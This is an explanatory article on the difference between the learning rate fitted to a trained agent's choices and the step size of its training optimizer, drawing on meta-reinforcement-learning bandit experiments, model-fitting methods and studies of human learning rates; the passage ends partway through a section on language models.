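# Two learning rates in a trained agent: the rate fitted to its choices and the step size of its training optimizer

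## What are the two learning rates?

A learning rate is a number that sets how much a learner adjusts after each error. Psychologists estimate learning rates for people and animals, and engineers choose them when they train neural networks. An artificial agent that learns from reward can have both kinds. One is fitted to the agent's choices and describes how quickly they shift as rewards come in. The other is the step size that someone picked for the algorithm that trained the agent. These are different quantities despite the shared name, and in a trained agent the fitted rate can be well above zero while the step size is exactly zero.

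### One agent, two kinds of learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained an agent on the two-armed bandit, a task that works like a pair of slot machines. On each trial the agent picks one of two arms, and that arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues drew new probabilities at random for each episode, a run of 100 trials, and kept them constant within it. They did not tell the agent the probabilities.

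The agent is a recurrent neural network, so its state on one trial feeds into its state on the next. Specifically, it is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network with 48 units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and a standard network of this size has roughly 10,000 of them. Its activations are the momentary outputs of the units. The network recomputes them on every trial from its previous activations and three inputs: its last choice, the reward that followed, and the trial number. When a new episode begins, the activations return to their starting values, so the agent keeps no memory of the previous pair of arms.

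A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the agent's weights over 20,000 training episodes to increase its reward. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights by setting that algorithm's learning rate to zero, and tested the agent on 300 new episodes. The agent started each episode not knowing which arm was better, but still learned this from the rewards. It lost less reward to wrong choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index method, which served as the optimal benchmark.

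Only the activations changed during the test. A reward enters the network as an input on the next trial and alters the activations, which leads to a different choice. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance. Hochreiter and colleagues had described the same effect outside reinforcement learning in 2001. At each step, their networks received the correct answer to the previous step, and they could improve on new tasks with constant weights.

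There are two learning processes, and one produces the other. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls the slow training the outer loop and the learning procedure it produces the inner loop. In the bandit experiment, the outer loop learned from two million choices (20,000 episodes of 100 trials), while the inner loop learned from only the 100 choices in a single episode. A meta-trained agent is a network that, after training on many related tasks, can learn a new one through its activations alone.

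The inner loop need not be a separate component. Beck and colleagues explain that when the inner loop is a general function of everything the agent has seen so far, one can treat it and the agent's policy as a single rule that maps a history of choices and rewards to the next choice. They use "trial" for the agent's whole time on one task, which may contain several episodes. Here, "trial" means one choice, as in the bandit literature.

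### The two update rules

To put a number on the inner loop, researchers describe the agent's choices with a simple model of behaviour. A common choice is the Rescorla–Wagner model. It assigns each arm a value V, an estimate of what the arm pays, and after each choice it updates the value of the chosen arm:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and the prediction error, r − V, is that reward minus the reward expected. The fitted learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to V. Suppose V is 0.5 and α is 0.2. A reward of 1 gives a prediction error of 0.5, and V rises to 0.6. A second reward of 1 gives an error of 0.4, and V rises to 0.68. If the arm then gives no reward, the error is −0.68 and V drops to 0.544.

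Applying the rule repeatedly makes the estimate a weighted average of past rewards. The latest reward on an arm has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. At an α of 0.5, the latest reward has half the total weight. At 0.1, it has a tenth, and a reward's weight halves after about seven more choices of the same arm. At an α of 1, the estimate equals the latest reward.

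Values alone do not produce choices, so the model also needs a choice rule. The usual one is the softmax, which for two arms is:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_left − V_right)))

The inverse temperature, β, sets how closely the agent's choices follow its learned values. If two arms have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 52% of the time when β is 1 and 73% of the time when β is 10. When β is 0, it picks at random regardless of what it has learned.

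These equations don't refer to a neural network, so a researcher can fit them to the choices of a student, a rat or an LSTM. A good fit does not show that the learner stores a number V. This is why Wang and colleagues call the fitted α their agent's "effective learning rate". The agent behaves roughly as a Rescorla–Wagner learner with that α would.

The outer loop has a different rule, and here the equation is the actual procedure that changed the network:

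θ ← θ − η∇L

The symbol θ stands for all the weights. L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The bandit agent's loss had one term for the quality of its choices, one for the accuracy of the network's reward forecasts, and one that kept the choices varied early in training. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The rule changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the optimizer step size, η, scales the change. RMSProp and Adam, two widely used optimizers, divide each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so that weights with large and small gradients receive steps of more similar size. Adam also averages the gradient over recent updates.

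| | Fitted learning rate (α) | Optimizer step size (η) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The value estimate V in a model of the agent's behaviour | The weights θ of the network |
| On what timescale | From trial to trial within an episode | From one weight update to the next, over the whole of training |
| Who or what sets it | Nobody directly; it follows from how the trained network responds to reward | The person who trains the network, or an automatic search |
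| Does it act during a frozen test? | Yes, in that choices still shift after rewards | No, since no weight changes |
| How one learns its value | By fitting the model to a record of choices and rewards | By reading the training configuration |

For their first bandit task, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of the step size η and the discount factor (which makes later rewards count for less), trained an agent with each, and reported the average of the best five. Researchers can sample η because it is an input to training, but they can't sample α, which is a property of the trained agent.

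Comparing the sizes of α and η directly means little, because α multiplies an error in predicted reward, while η multiplies a slope in a space of thousands of weights. For a bandit whose odds change within an episode, Wang and colleagues used an η of 0.001, while the best constant α for a Rescorla–Wagner learner on that task was 0.5. Although this α is 500 times as large as η, it doesn't follow that the inner loop is 500 times faster.

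### Why they have the same name

The two rates share a name because psychologists and engineers arrived at nearly the same formula. In psychology, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972) modeled how animals come to expect food or a shock after a cue such as a tone. In their model, the association between cue and outcome grows in proportion to the difference between the most that the outcome can support and what all the cues present already predict. The animal therefore learns nothing from an outcome it fully expects. The model built on earlier work, in particular the linear-operator model that Bush and Mosteller published in 1951.

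The 1972 version had two rate constants, α for how noticeable the cue is and β for the outcome. Later users merged them into a single α. The softmax, whose β is unrelated to the original one, was added later because Rescorla and Wagner did not specify how associations turn into responses. Students now meet the one-constant form first. *Models of Learning*, a university tutorial, introduces it with two slot machines whose payouts drift, and calls α the learning rate. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) traces the model's influence beyond animal conditioning to verbal learning, social psychology, how people form categories, and colour aftereffects.

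The engineering side is twelve years older. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) described a pattern classifier they had built and named Adaline, for "adaptive linear". An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches. The machine multiplied the sixteen signals by adjustable weights, added the results to a seventeenth weight that set the threshold, and showed the sum on a meter. The operator compared the reading with the desired output and turned each of the seventeen knobs, one per weight, far enough to remove one seventeenth of the error. This brought the error on that pattern to zero. Adjusting for the next pattern disturbed the setting somewhat, so the operator repeated the routine until the errors stayed small.

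Adaline's routine corrects the whole error at once, but Widrow and Hoff also analysed more gradual searches, in which a "worker" makes predictions and a "boss" adjusts the worker. The boss takes steps proportional to the measured slope of the error, and the constant of proportionality, which they called the loop gain, corresponds to η. For an error curve of the form a(x − b)² + c, the search converges only if the size of the gain is below 1/a, and at half that limit it reaches the minimum in a single step. A sensible η therefore depends on how sharply the loss curves, which a designer seldom knows beforehand, whereas an α of 0.2 moves the estimate by a fifth of the prediction error in any task.

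Widrow and Hoff also found a trade-off between speed and precision, because fast adaptation picks up more noise from small samples. The Rescorla–Wagner model has the same trade-off. With a high α, value estimates follow the latest rewards, including lucky ones. Lowering α averages out the luck but makes the estimates slower to adjust to a real change.

In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of modern reinforcement learning, pointed out that the formulas match. In their later paper *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, they credit Widrow and Hoff with first describing the Rescorla–Wagner learning rule as a procedure for networks. Teaching texts have since presented the two traditions together. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* bases its models of conditioning on the gradient methods of the preceding chapter. In *An introduction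 to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) derives value updates from gradient descent on a squared error and calls the constant in his simulations, 0.05 in one case, "a learning rate of α".

Jensen's usage is correct for the learner he has in mind. Gradient descent changes that learner's values directly, so one constant can be both the rate fitted to its choices and the optimizer's step size. In the recurrent bandit agent, gradient descent changes the weights, and it has stopped by the time anyone fits an α to the test episodes.

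Both meanings also appear together in research on people. The eLife article *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* opens with the Rescorla–Wagner update and its α, notes that people adapt their learning rates to their surroundings, and then mentions Adam as a breakthrough that let artificial systems set their learning rate adaptively. The analogy is fair because the step size in both cases depends on what the learner has encountered so far, but the article does not claim that people run Adam.

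The experiments behind the article concern only α. Fifty participants dropped a cage into the sea to catch crabs at six places around an island, with ten drops per visit. The cage and the crabs both had visible positions, so the researchers could calculate a learning rate on every trial as the share of the distance to the last crabs that the participant moved the cage. On the fast time scale, this rate fell from trial to trial within a visit. On the slow time scale, it came to differ between places. After the first crabs of a visit, participants moved the cage further at places where the crabs' positions were reliable than at places where they were noisy, even though the researchers had arranged for first errors to look the same everywhere. Participants must have learned this on earlier visits. A second experiment with 53 people found the same difference. Both time scales belong to α, but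 the slow one is more like an outer loop because it tunes how a person learns on the next visit.

### Parameters and latent variables

The crab experiment raises the question of whether α is fixed or changes over time. The answer depends on whether the model treats α as a parameter or a latent variable. A parameter has a single value for a whole stretch of data, while a latent variable is a quantity inside the model that changes from trial to trial. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, α and β are parameters, and the value and the prediction error are latent variables. In the worked example above, α stayed at 0.2 while V went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.544. Researchers don't observe those values directly in a bandit task. They first estimate α and β from the choices, then run the model through the same choices and rewards and record V and the prediction error at each trial.

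Other models turn the learning rate into a latent variable. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, uses the same update but recomputes the rate each time from how uncertain the current estimate is. The fitted parameter is the initial uncertainty. If that equals the noise in a single measurement, the rate runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In another model, which the eLife article names after Bai, the learner starts from an initial rate and adjusts it up or down according to its prediction errors. The fitted parameters are the initial rate and a decay rate.

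The article compared all three models on the crab data, with and without separate starting values for the different noise levels. The Bai model with separate starting values predicted the participants' behaviour best. It beat the corresponding Rescorla–Wagner model by 299 points on the article's measure of predictive fit, with a standard error of 67. The Kalman filter did worst, even though it describes the statistically ideal learner. A constant α therefore leaves out the decline in these participants' learning rates. An investigator can still fit one, but the result will be a kind of average over the falling rate.

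The distinction between a parameter and a latent variable matters when comparing a behavioural model with a network's activations. A latent variable has a value on every trial, so one can check whether it rises and falls with the activations. A constant α cannot be compared this way within an episode, because it varies only between episodes, conditions or agents. The optimizer step size η does not appear in the behavioural model, so it is neither a parameter nor a latent variable of that model. Engineers often shrink η during training, but it then varies over weight updates, all of which come before the first trial of a frozen test.

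## How is a learning rate estimated from an agent's choices?

No single choice reveals an agent's α, so researchers look for the α that makes the whole record of choices most probable. They run the Rescorla–Wagner model through the agent's own choices and rewards, and at each trial they note the probability the model gave to the choice the agent made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the record for one pair of α and β values. The researchers then try other values and keep the pair with the highest likelihood. This method is called maximum-likelihood estimation. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains it for beginners using the two-armed bandit.

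### A fit by hand

Suppose an agent chooses between arms A and B four times. It picks A and gets a reward, picks A again and gets nothing, picks B and gets a reward, and picks B once more. The model starts both values at 0.5, and β is 5. The first candidate for α is 0.6.

On the first trial the two values are equal, so the model gives A a probability of 0.50. The reward then raises A's value to 0.8, and the softmax gives the second choice of A a probability of 0.82. That choice earns no reward, and A's value drops to 0.32. B still has its starting value of 0.5, so the model gives the third choice, B, a probability of 0.71. The reward raises B's value to 0.8, and the last choice, also B, has a probability of 0.92. The outcome of the last choice doesn't matter because no later choice depends on it.

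| Trial | Choice and outcome | Values of A and B before the choice (α = 0.6) | Probability of the choice (α = 0.6) | Values of A and B before the choice (α = 0.1) | Probability of the choice (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, reward | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, no reward | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 and 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | B, reward | 0.32 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.495 and 0.5 | 0.51 |
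| 4 | B | 0.32 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.495 and 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Product | | | about 0.27 | | about 0.08 |

The record is about three times as likely with an α of 0.6 as with an α of 0.1, because the agent stayed with A after a reward and left it after a single failure. A learner with an α of 0.1 would barely have changed its values by then, so the model gives each choice a probability close to one half.

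However, with β at 5, the likelihood keeps rising as α increases past 0.6, reaching about 0.42 at α's upper limit of 1. Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at the edge of the allowed range is often a sign of a problem, which here is that four choices are far too few. These four choices also don't distinguish the effects of α and β, since an α of 0.1 with a β of 500 gives a likelihood of 0.46. Researchers should therefore report both parameters.

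Real records are longer, so their likelihoods are tiny. The product of 1,100 probabilities of 0.5 is so small that a computer's standard number format rounds it to zero. Researchers therefore use the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which has its maximum at the same α and β. A meta-trained agent's memory resets at the start of each episode, so researchers also reset the fitted model's values to their starting point there, and they sum the logarithms over all episodes. To track a learning rate that changes, they can refit α in a sliding window of trials.

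With only two parameters, a computer can try every combination on a fine grid. Models with more parameters need a search routine, which starts at one set of values and moves towards higher likelihood. The routine can get stuck at a local maximum, and Wilson and Collins show this happening even in a model with two parameters, a learning rate and a weight for working memory. Their remedy is to start the search from many random points and keep the best result.

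The only data the fit uses are the agent's choices and rewards, not its weights, training gradients or training records. This is why Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, could fit Rescorla–Wagner models to a language model that they queried only through its programming interface. It also means that if two agents trained with different step sizes produced the same choices and rewards, the fit would return the same α for both. The search routine may follow a gradient, but that is the slope of the likelihood with respect to α and β, and following it changes those two numbers in the investigator's model without changing the agent.

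### Can the procedure recover a known rate?

A fitting routine returns an α for any record of choices, even one from an agent that presses buttons at random. One check is parameter recovery, in which the investigator simulates learners with known α and β, fits the model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. If they disagree, either the code has a bug or the experiment provides too little information to estimate the parameters.

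Wilson and Collins did this with 1,000 simulated Rescorla–Wagner learners. Each made 1,000 choices between an arm that gave a reward 20% of the time and one that gave a reward 80% of the time. They drew each learner's α at random between 0 and 1 and let β vary widely. The estimates mostly agreed with the true values, but those of β were accurate only between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of α were also more likely to be wrong by over 0.25. At a very low β, choices hardly depend on the learned values, so they carry little information about how those values change. At a very high β, the learner nearly always takes the arm with the higher learned value, so the size of the difference hardly affects its choices.

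The simulated experiment should therefore resemble the real one in its number of trials, reward probabilities and parameter ranges. Good recovery over 1,000 trials with one pair of arms doesn't guarantee good recovery over a single 100-trial episode of the bandit agent from the previous section. Unlike a human participant, an artificial agent can be run for thousands of episodes, which can make the sampling error very small.

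More data will not correct a model that leaves out something that affects choices, though. In another simulation, Wilson and Collins had learners play ten bandits of 50 trials each and gave them a preference for the arm on one side, regardless of reward. When the fitted model had no term for this preference, its estimates of both α and β were poor, because the biased choices could only be fitted as noise or as a result of learning. When Wilson and Collins added the term and refitted the same choices, the estimates became much more accurate.

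Even perfect parameter recovery shows only that the fitting procedure works when the fitted model produced the choices, which is not guaranteed for a trained network.

### Comparing models

Since the estimate depends on the model, researchers usually fit several. For the two-armed bandit, Wilson and Collins consider five:

- random choice, perhaps with a preference for one arm
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure, with occasional random choices
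- the Rescorla–Wagner model with a softmax
- a choice kernel, which tracks how often the agent has recently picked each arm and tends to repeat those picks, whatever they paid
- the Rescorla–Wagner model combined with a choice kernel

The choice kernel has its own learning rate, which sets how quickly a habit forms. Its update has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but replaces the reward with 1 if the agent picked the arm and 0 if it did not. An agent can therefore have two fitted rates, one for habits and one for rewards.

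Comparing the raw likelihoods of the five models would favour the most complicated one, as extra parameters almost always improve the fit to the data used for fitting. One common correction is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L̂ + k log T

Here L̂ is the model's maximum likelihood (not the training loss, which is also written L), k is its number of parameters, and T is the number of trials. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. An additional parameter lowers the BIC only if it multiplies the maximum likelihood by more than the square root of T, which is 10 for 100 trials.

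Wilson and Collins checked this comparison by simulating each of the five models 100 times, fitting all five to every simulated record, and counting how often the BIC selected the model that had generated the record. When the simulated choices could be very noisy, the BIC always selected random choice for its own data, but it selected the combined model for only 30% of the records that model had generated. The combined model's choices often looked like a simpler model's, and the BIC penalises complexity. Selection of the combined model was therefore strong evidence for it. If all five models were equally likely beforehand, the combined model had generated the data in 97% of the cases where it was selected, compared with 54% for random choice. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart.

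Comparing models by BIC only ranks the candidates against each other, so one of them will have the lowest BIC even if none resembles what the agent does.

### Does the fitted model behave like the agent?

The likelihood measures how well a model predicts the agent's next choice from the agent's true history up to that point, but not how the model would behave by itself. To test its behaviour, the investigator simulates the model on the same task with the fitted α and β, using the choices and rewards generated in the simulation as its history, and analyses the results in the same way as the agent's.

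The two tests can disagree. Wilson and Collins describe an example in which Stefano Palminteri and colleagues simulated a reinforcement learner on a reversal task, where the better arm becomes the worse one partway through. They then fitted two models to its choices, a choice kernel and win-stay-lose-shift. The choice kernel fit better because a learner that has found the good arm mostly repeats itself, so a model that predicts repetition is right on most trials. But the choice kernel ignores rewards, and when simulated by itself it could not switch when the better arm changed, whereas win-stay-lose-shift could. Wilson and Collins would discard the choice kernel, but they also take its better fit as a warning that win-stay-lose-shift is missing something important.

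In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger model, Centaur. Marcel Binz and colleagues had made Centaur by fine-tuning a large language model on human data from 160 experiments, and proposed using it to simulate participants in new studies. Namazova and colleagues gave it a reversal task with two arms. For the first 50 trials, one arm gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the probabilities swapped without notice.

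The choices used for the prediction test were simulated on this task by a Rescorla–Wagner model with an α of 0.5 and a β of 2.5, run with 32 random seeds. Centaur was given each simulated learner's true history and predicted the learner's next choice more accurately than Llama 3.1 70B, the general-purpose language model it is based on.

The researchers then let Centaur play by itself, so that its history contained only its own choices and their rewards. On average, it shifted only weakly away from the first arm after the swap, and its runs varied widely. In some, it settled on the first arm and never switched. In others, it chose that arm between 40% and 60% of the time, which looks more like guessing than learning. Llama, the worse predictor, came closer to reversing its choices as the Rescorla–Wagner learners did.

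A likely reason is that the prediction test gave the model the learner's true history. After a learner switches arms, that history includes the switch, so a model that mainly repeats recent choices will predict the following ones well. When the same model plays by itself, it has to produce the switch itself.

This test doesn't measure how well Centaur predicts people on this task, because the choices came from a simulation. Namazova and colleagues used human choices for a second bandit task, in which participants had either one or six free choices left. People tend to explore more when they have six, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model, but when it played by itself, it did not explore more when it had six choices left.

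Simulation can also show that a model is wrong even though it predicts an agent's choices well. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, a simulated agent had to learn the correct action for each of three pictures but could not see the pictures. They fitted a model that does take the pictures into account. It predicted the blind agent's choices better than those of an agent that learned the way the model assumes, because the blind agent happened to choose less noisily. The mistake became clear when they ran the fitted model, which learned the task far better than the blind agent had.

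An obvious check on a reversal task is to compare how many trials the trained network and the fitted Rescorla–Wagner model each need to switch after the arms swap. If the network takes three trials and the model takes fifteen, α does not describe how the network learns, even if the model's likelihood is high.

### What the estimate means

Suppose the fitted model passes all of these checks. It still doesn't follow that the agent applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because a quite different procedure can produce the same values. Take a learner that only counts. For each arm it keeps the number of rewards s and the number of choices n, and it estimates the chance of a reward as (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is what Bayesian inference gives if every reward probability is equally plausible at the start. After one more outcome r, the estimate changes as follows:

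V ← V + (r − V)/(n + 3)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner update with a rate of 1/3 after the first choice of an arm, 1/4 after the second, 1/5 after the third, and so on. Yet the learner never calculates a prediction error or stores a learning rate. As with the crab data, a fitted constant α would average over this falling rate, and the average would depend on the length of the episodes. In a related result for a bandit with two symmetric arms, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that both the estimates and the decisions of a Bayesian learner can be rewritten as a Rescorla–Wagner model with a changing rate.

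Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, argue that infinitely many algorithms would fit any given behaviour equally well. They illustrate the problem with data from 187 young people who learned which button went with each of several pictures. The learning rate did not change with age when they fitted a standard reinforcement-learning model to blocks with three pictures, but it rose with age when they fitted the model to blocks with five. The same people did both versions of the task, which differed only in the number of pictures.

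Fitting all the blocks together with a model that also included working memory removed the conflict. Participants can hold three pictures in mind, so they learned the three-picture blocks mostly through working memory, whose capacity was unrelated to age. The slower process of learning from reward mattered more with five pictures, and its rate rose with age. The standard model did not include working memory separately, so its α for the three-picture blocks mostly reflected memory.

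Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested the same people on three tasks. Their main analysis included 247 participants aged 8 to 30. For each task, they chose the best of many models. These models could have two learning rates, α+ for rewarded choices and α− for unrewarded ones.

| Task | How rewards worked | Mean α+ | Mean α− |
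|---|---|---|---|
| Match each of four butterflies to a flower | The correct flower paid 70% of the time, the wrong one 30% | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Find a coin in one of two boxes | The correct box paid 75% of the time, the other never, and the correct box changed without notice | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn a key for each of two to five pictures | The correct key always paid | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The mean α+ was eleven times as high in the box task as in the key task. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. People with a high α+ in the butterfly task tended to have a high α+ in the other two tasks, but α+ in the box task did not predict α+ in the key task. α− showed opposite patterns across age in the box and key tasks. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that "we cannot measure an individual's 'intrinsic learning rate'".

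Reviewers of *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* objected that comparing absolute values was something of a straw man, because the field doesn't expect learning rates to be identical across tasks. The objection is fair for the comparison of means, but it applies less to the weak correlations and the opposite age trends. The reviewers also proposed simulating agents that use the same parameters in every task, to see how much agreement the method could find at best. Eckstein and colleagues ran such a simulation, which addresses the worry that noisy fitting hid a stable trait. The method detected the agents' shared parameters, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks, people's fitted parameters agreed significantly less across tasks than the agents' did. An exception was α+ between the butterfly and box tasks.

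The study does not show how much of the variation came from the tasks and how much from the models. The model for the key task included working memory, so its α+ of 0.07 describes only the learning that working memory did not account for. The model for the box task did not include working memory, but it included a tendency to repeat choices and learning about the box the participant had not opened. Eckstein and colleagues considered fitting one model to all three tasks but decided against it because it would have been too simple for some tasks or needlessly complex for others.

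## What shows that the two can come apart?

People's fitted learning rates change with the task, but nobody knows what in a brain would correspond to η, so researchers can't compare the two rates in people. In a trained network, they know η and can set it to zero, then fit α to the network's choices.

In 2016, Wang and colleagues wrote that their bandit agent had learned a procedure whose effective learning rate "can differ dramatically" from that of the procedure used to train the agent. How far a reward shifts the agent's next choice depends on its trained weights, and needn't match the size of the optimizer's steps.

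### The volatile bandit

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with five co-authors, measured such a difference in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They mainly propose that dopamine slowly trains the brain's prefrontal cortex by changing its synapses, until the cortex can learn from rewards through its activity alone. They tested this idea in six simulations, most of them using a 48-unit LSTM network like the 2016 bandit agent.

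One simulation uses a two-armed bandit that Behrens and colleagues designed for people in 2007. The two arms' reward probabilities always add up to one. They stay the same in stable blocks and swap repeatedly in volatile blocks. Behrens and colleagues found that people had higher fitted learning rates in volatile blocks, where old rewards go out of date sooner.

The network met both conditions in training and again in the test, but with different probabilities:

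| | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The better arm pays 75% of the time and the arms never swap | The better arm always pays, and the arms swap with a 20% chance on each trial |
| Test | The better arm pays 75% of the time for 100 trials | The better arm pays 80% of the time, and the arms swap every 25 trials for 100 trials |

During training, the condition changed at random moments without a signal. In the test, half of each episode was stable and the other half volatile, in either order. The rewards varied in size, and the network received the size of each arm's possible reward before it chose.

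Wang and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 episodes of 200 trials, or eight million choices, using RMSProp with an η of 0.00005. They then froze the weights and ran 400 test episodes. To see how α changed within an episode, they fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model to a ten-trial window that moved forward one trial at a time. Each fit combined the same ten trials from all episodes with the same order of blocks. If the two block orders were equally common, each fit used 2,000 choices. Earlier trials affected the fits indirectly, because they determined the model's values at the start of the window.

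The fitted α was higher in volatile blocks than in stable ones, as it had been in people. Wang and colleagues tested the fitting method on simulated choices from a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a constant α, and the method recovered the true rate without bias, so the rise in volatile blocks is unlikely to be a by-product of the fitting.

The size of the rise partly reflects how Wang and colleagues set up the training. In volatile stretches of training, the better arm always paid, so the network could tell from a single outcome which arm was better at that moment. Behrens and colleagues had used a model that did not link volatility to the reward probabilities in this way, and adjusting the learning rate made less difference to the reward under that model. Wang and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for networks trained under it, but do not show them.

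They also tested whether the units' activity reflected volatility. For each episode, they checked whether a unit's activity differed between the stable and volatile halves, after controlling for the previous reward, the next action and the current reward probability. With the significance threshold corrected for the number of units, an average of 37 ± 1% of the units passed, or about 18 of the 48.

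However, volatility changes only once in a test episode, at the halfway point, so a unit whose activity drifts over the episode could also pass the test. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which compared different episodes at the same trial, but the 37% figure comes from the analysis within episodes. A correlation also doesn't show that a unit controls how strongly the network responds to rewards. To test that, one would have to alter the unit's activity and see whether α changes.

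### Is α really larger than η?

Wang and colleagues note that the fitted rates were "orders of magnitude larger" than the training step size, η = 0.00005, and take this to illustrate that the learned algorithm can differ from the one that produced it. The conclusion is right, but the ratio of the two numbers is weak evidence for it, because η depends on the units chosen for the weights.

Suppose an engineer writes a weight w as c·u, where c is a constant, and trains u instead of w. The network computes the same outputs as before. But changing u by a small amount changes w by c times as much, so the slope of the loss with respect to u is c times the slope with respect to w:

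∂L/∂u = c · ∂L/∂w

Under plain gradient descent with a step size η′, one update changes u by −η′c · ∂L/∂w. Since w is c·u, the same update changes w by −η′c² · ∂L/∂w. To change w by the original amount, −η · ∂L/∂w, the engineer must choose:

η′ = η/c²

If η is 0.00005, then η′ is 0.5 when c is 0.01 and 0.000000005 when c is 100. With matching starting weights, all these versions of the training produce the same network after every update, and so the same choices and the same α. But an engineer who used c = 0.01 would report a step size that looks like an ordinary fitted rate, while one who used c = 100 would report a step size a hundred million times smaller.

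The formula for the matching step size depends on the optimizer. RMSProp divides by recent gradients, which cancels the factor c in the slope. A change in u is still multiplied by c when it reaches w, so the matching step size is η/c (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). In the volatile bandit, a c of 0.0001 would turn the reported step size of 0.00005 into 0.5 without changing the trained network.

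The fitted α doesn't have this problem because it is a fraction. If a researcher records rewards in cents instead of dollars, the rewards, values and prediction errors all become 100 times as large, but α stays the same. Only β changes, falling to a hundredth of its original value.

Training took eight million trials, whereas the trained network had 25 trials to find the better arm before the arms swapped again. The trained network therefore learns much faster, but the two processes learn different things. Training has to find a procedure that works for many bandits, and that procedure then has to find the better arm of a single bandit.

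### What frozen weights show

A test with frozen weights avoids the problem of units, because a step size of zero is still zero when divided by c². If the optimizer caused the shifts in choice that α describes, freezing the weights would stop them. In the volatile bandit the shifts continued, and the rate fitted to them rose and fell within an episode while the step size was zero throughout.

Freezing the weights shows that η plays no role during the test. But η could still have influenced α earlier, since a different step size might have led training to a different network. Studying that influence would require training networks with several step sizes and comparing their fitted rates. Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for the volatile bandit, but these differed only in their random seeds.

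Wang and colleagues also simulated a task in which the frozen network could not already have the answers in its weights, because the test images came from a set of 1,000 that were not used in training. The task was based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. In each episode, the network was shown the same two images on six trials, in positions that changed at random. One image always gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1.

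When shown new images, the trained network guessed on the first trial and was almost always right from the second, after a single outcome and with no change to its weights. Wang and colleagues had trained it with an η of 0.00075. They did not fit an α, and the task would provide little information about its value, because the outcomes are so reliable that nearly any α above zero would produce one-trial learning if β were high enough. In training, only 14 of 50 networks reached the highest level of performance.

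Another simulation shows more directly that rewards act through the activations. The network chose between a safe arm, which always gave a reward of 1, and a risky arm, which gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%. In this version, the part of the network that chose the arm received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. Wang and colleagues froze the weights and altered that input. When they subtracted 4 from the prediction error each time the risky arm gave a reward, the network chose that arm less often. When they added 1 each time it gave no reward, the network chose it more often. Stopper and colleagues had found similar shifts in rats whose dopamine signals they blocked or triggered.

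The standard explanation of the rat experiment is that dopamine changes the strength of synapses. In the simulation, the same kind of signal changed behaviour without changing any weight. A prediction error can therefore have two separate effects in such a network. During training, it helps determine the gradient, which the step size η then scales. It can also influence the next choice by changing the activations, even when the weights are frozen for a test. The simulation shows that a change in preference after a prediction error is not in itself evidence of a weight update, but it does not show which effect occurred in the rats.

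The learned procedure can even be of a different kind from the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues showed this with the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two places, each of which gives a reward with some probability. Option A leads to the first place 80% of the time and to the second 20% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Suppose the agent picks A, ends up in the second place, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only links actions to rewards, becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner, which uses its knowledge of where the options lead, becomes more likely to pick B, because B usually leads to the place that gave the reward.

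Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, yet with frozen weights it behaved like a model-based learner. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors did not explain. The network was therefore running a different algorithm from the one that had trained it, and changing a learning rate would not turn one into the other.

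### One set of weights, several fitted rates

If α reflected the training step size, a network with fixed weights should have the same α in every task. This is easy to check with large language models. Researchers list the previous choices and rewards in the prompt and ask for the next choice. The list grows with each trial, but the weights don't change.

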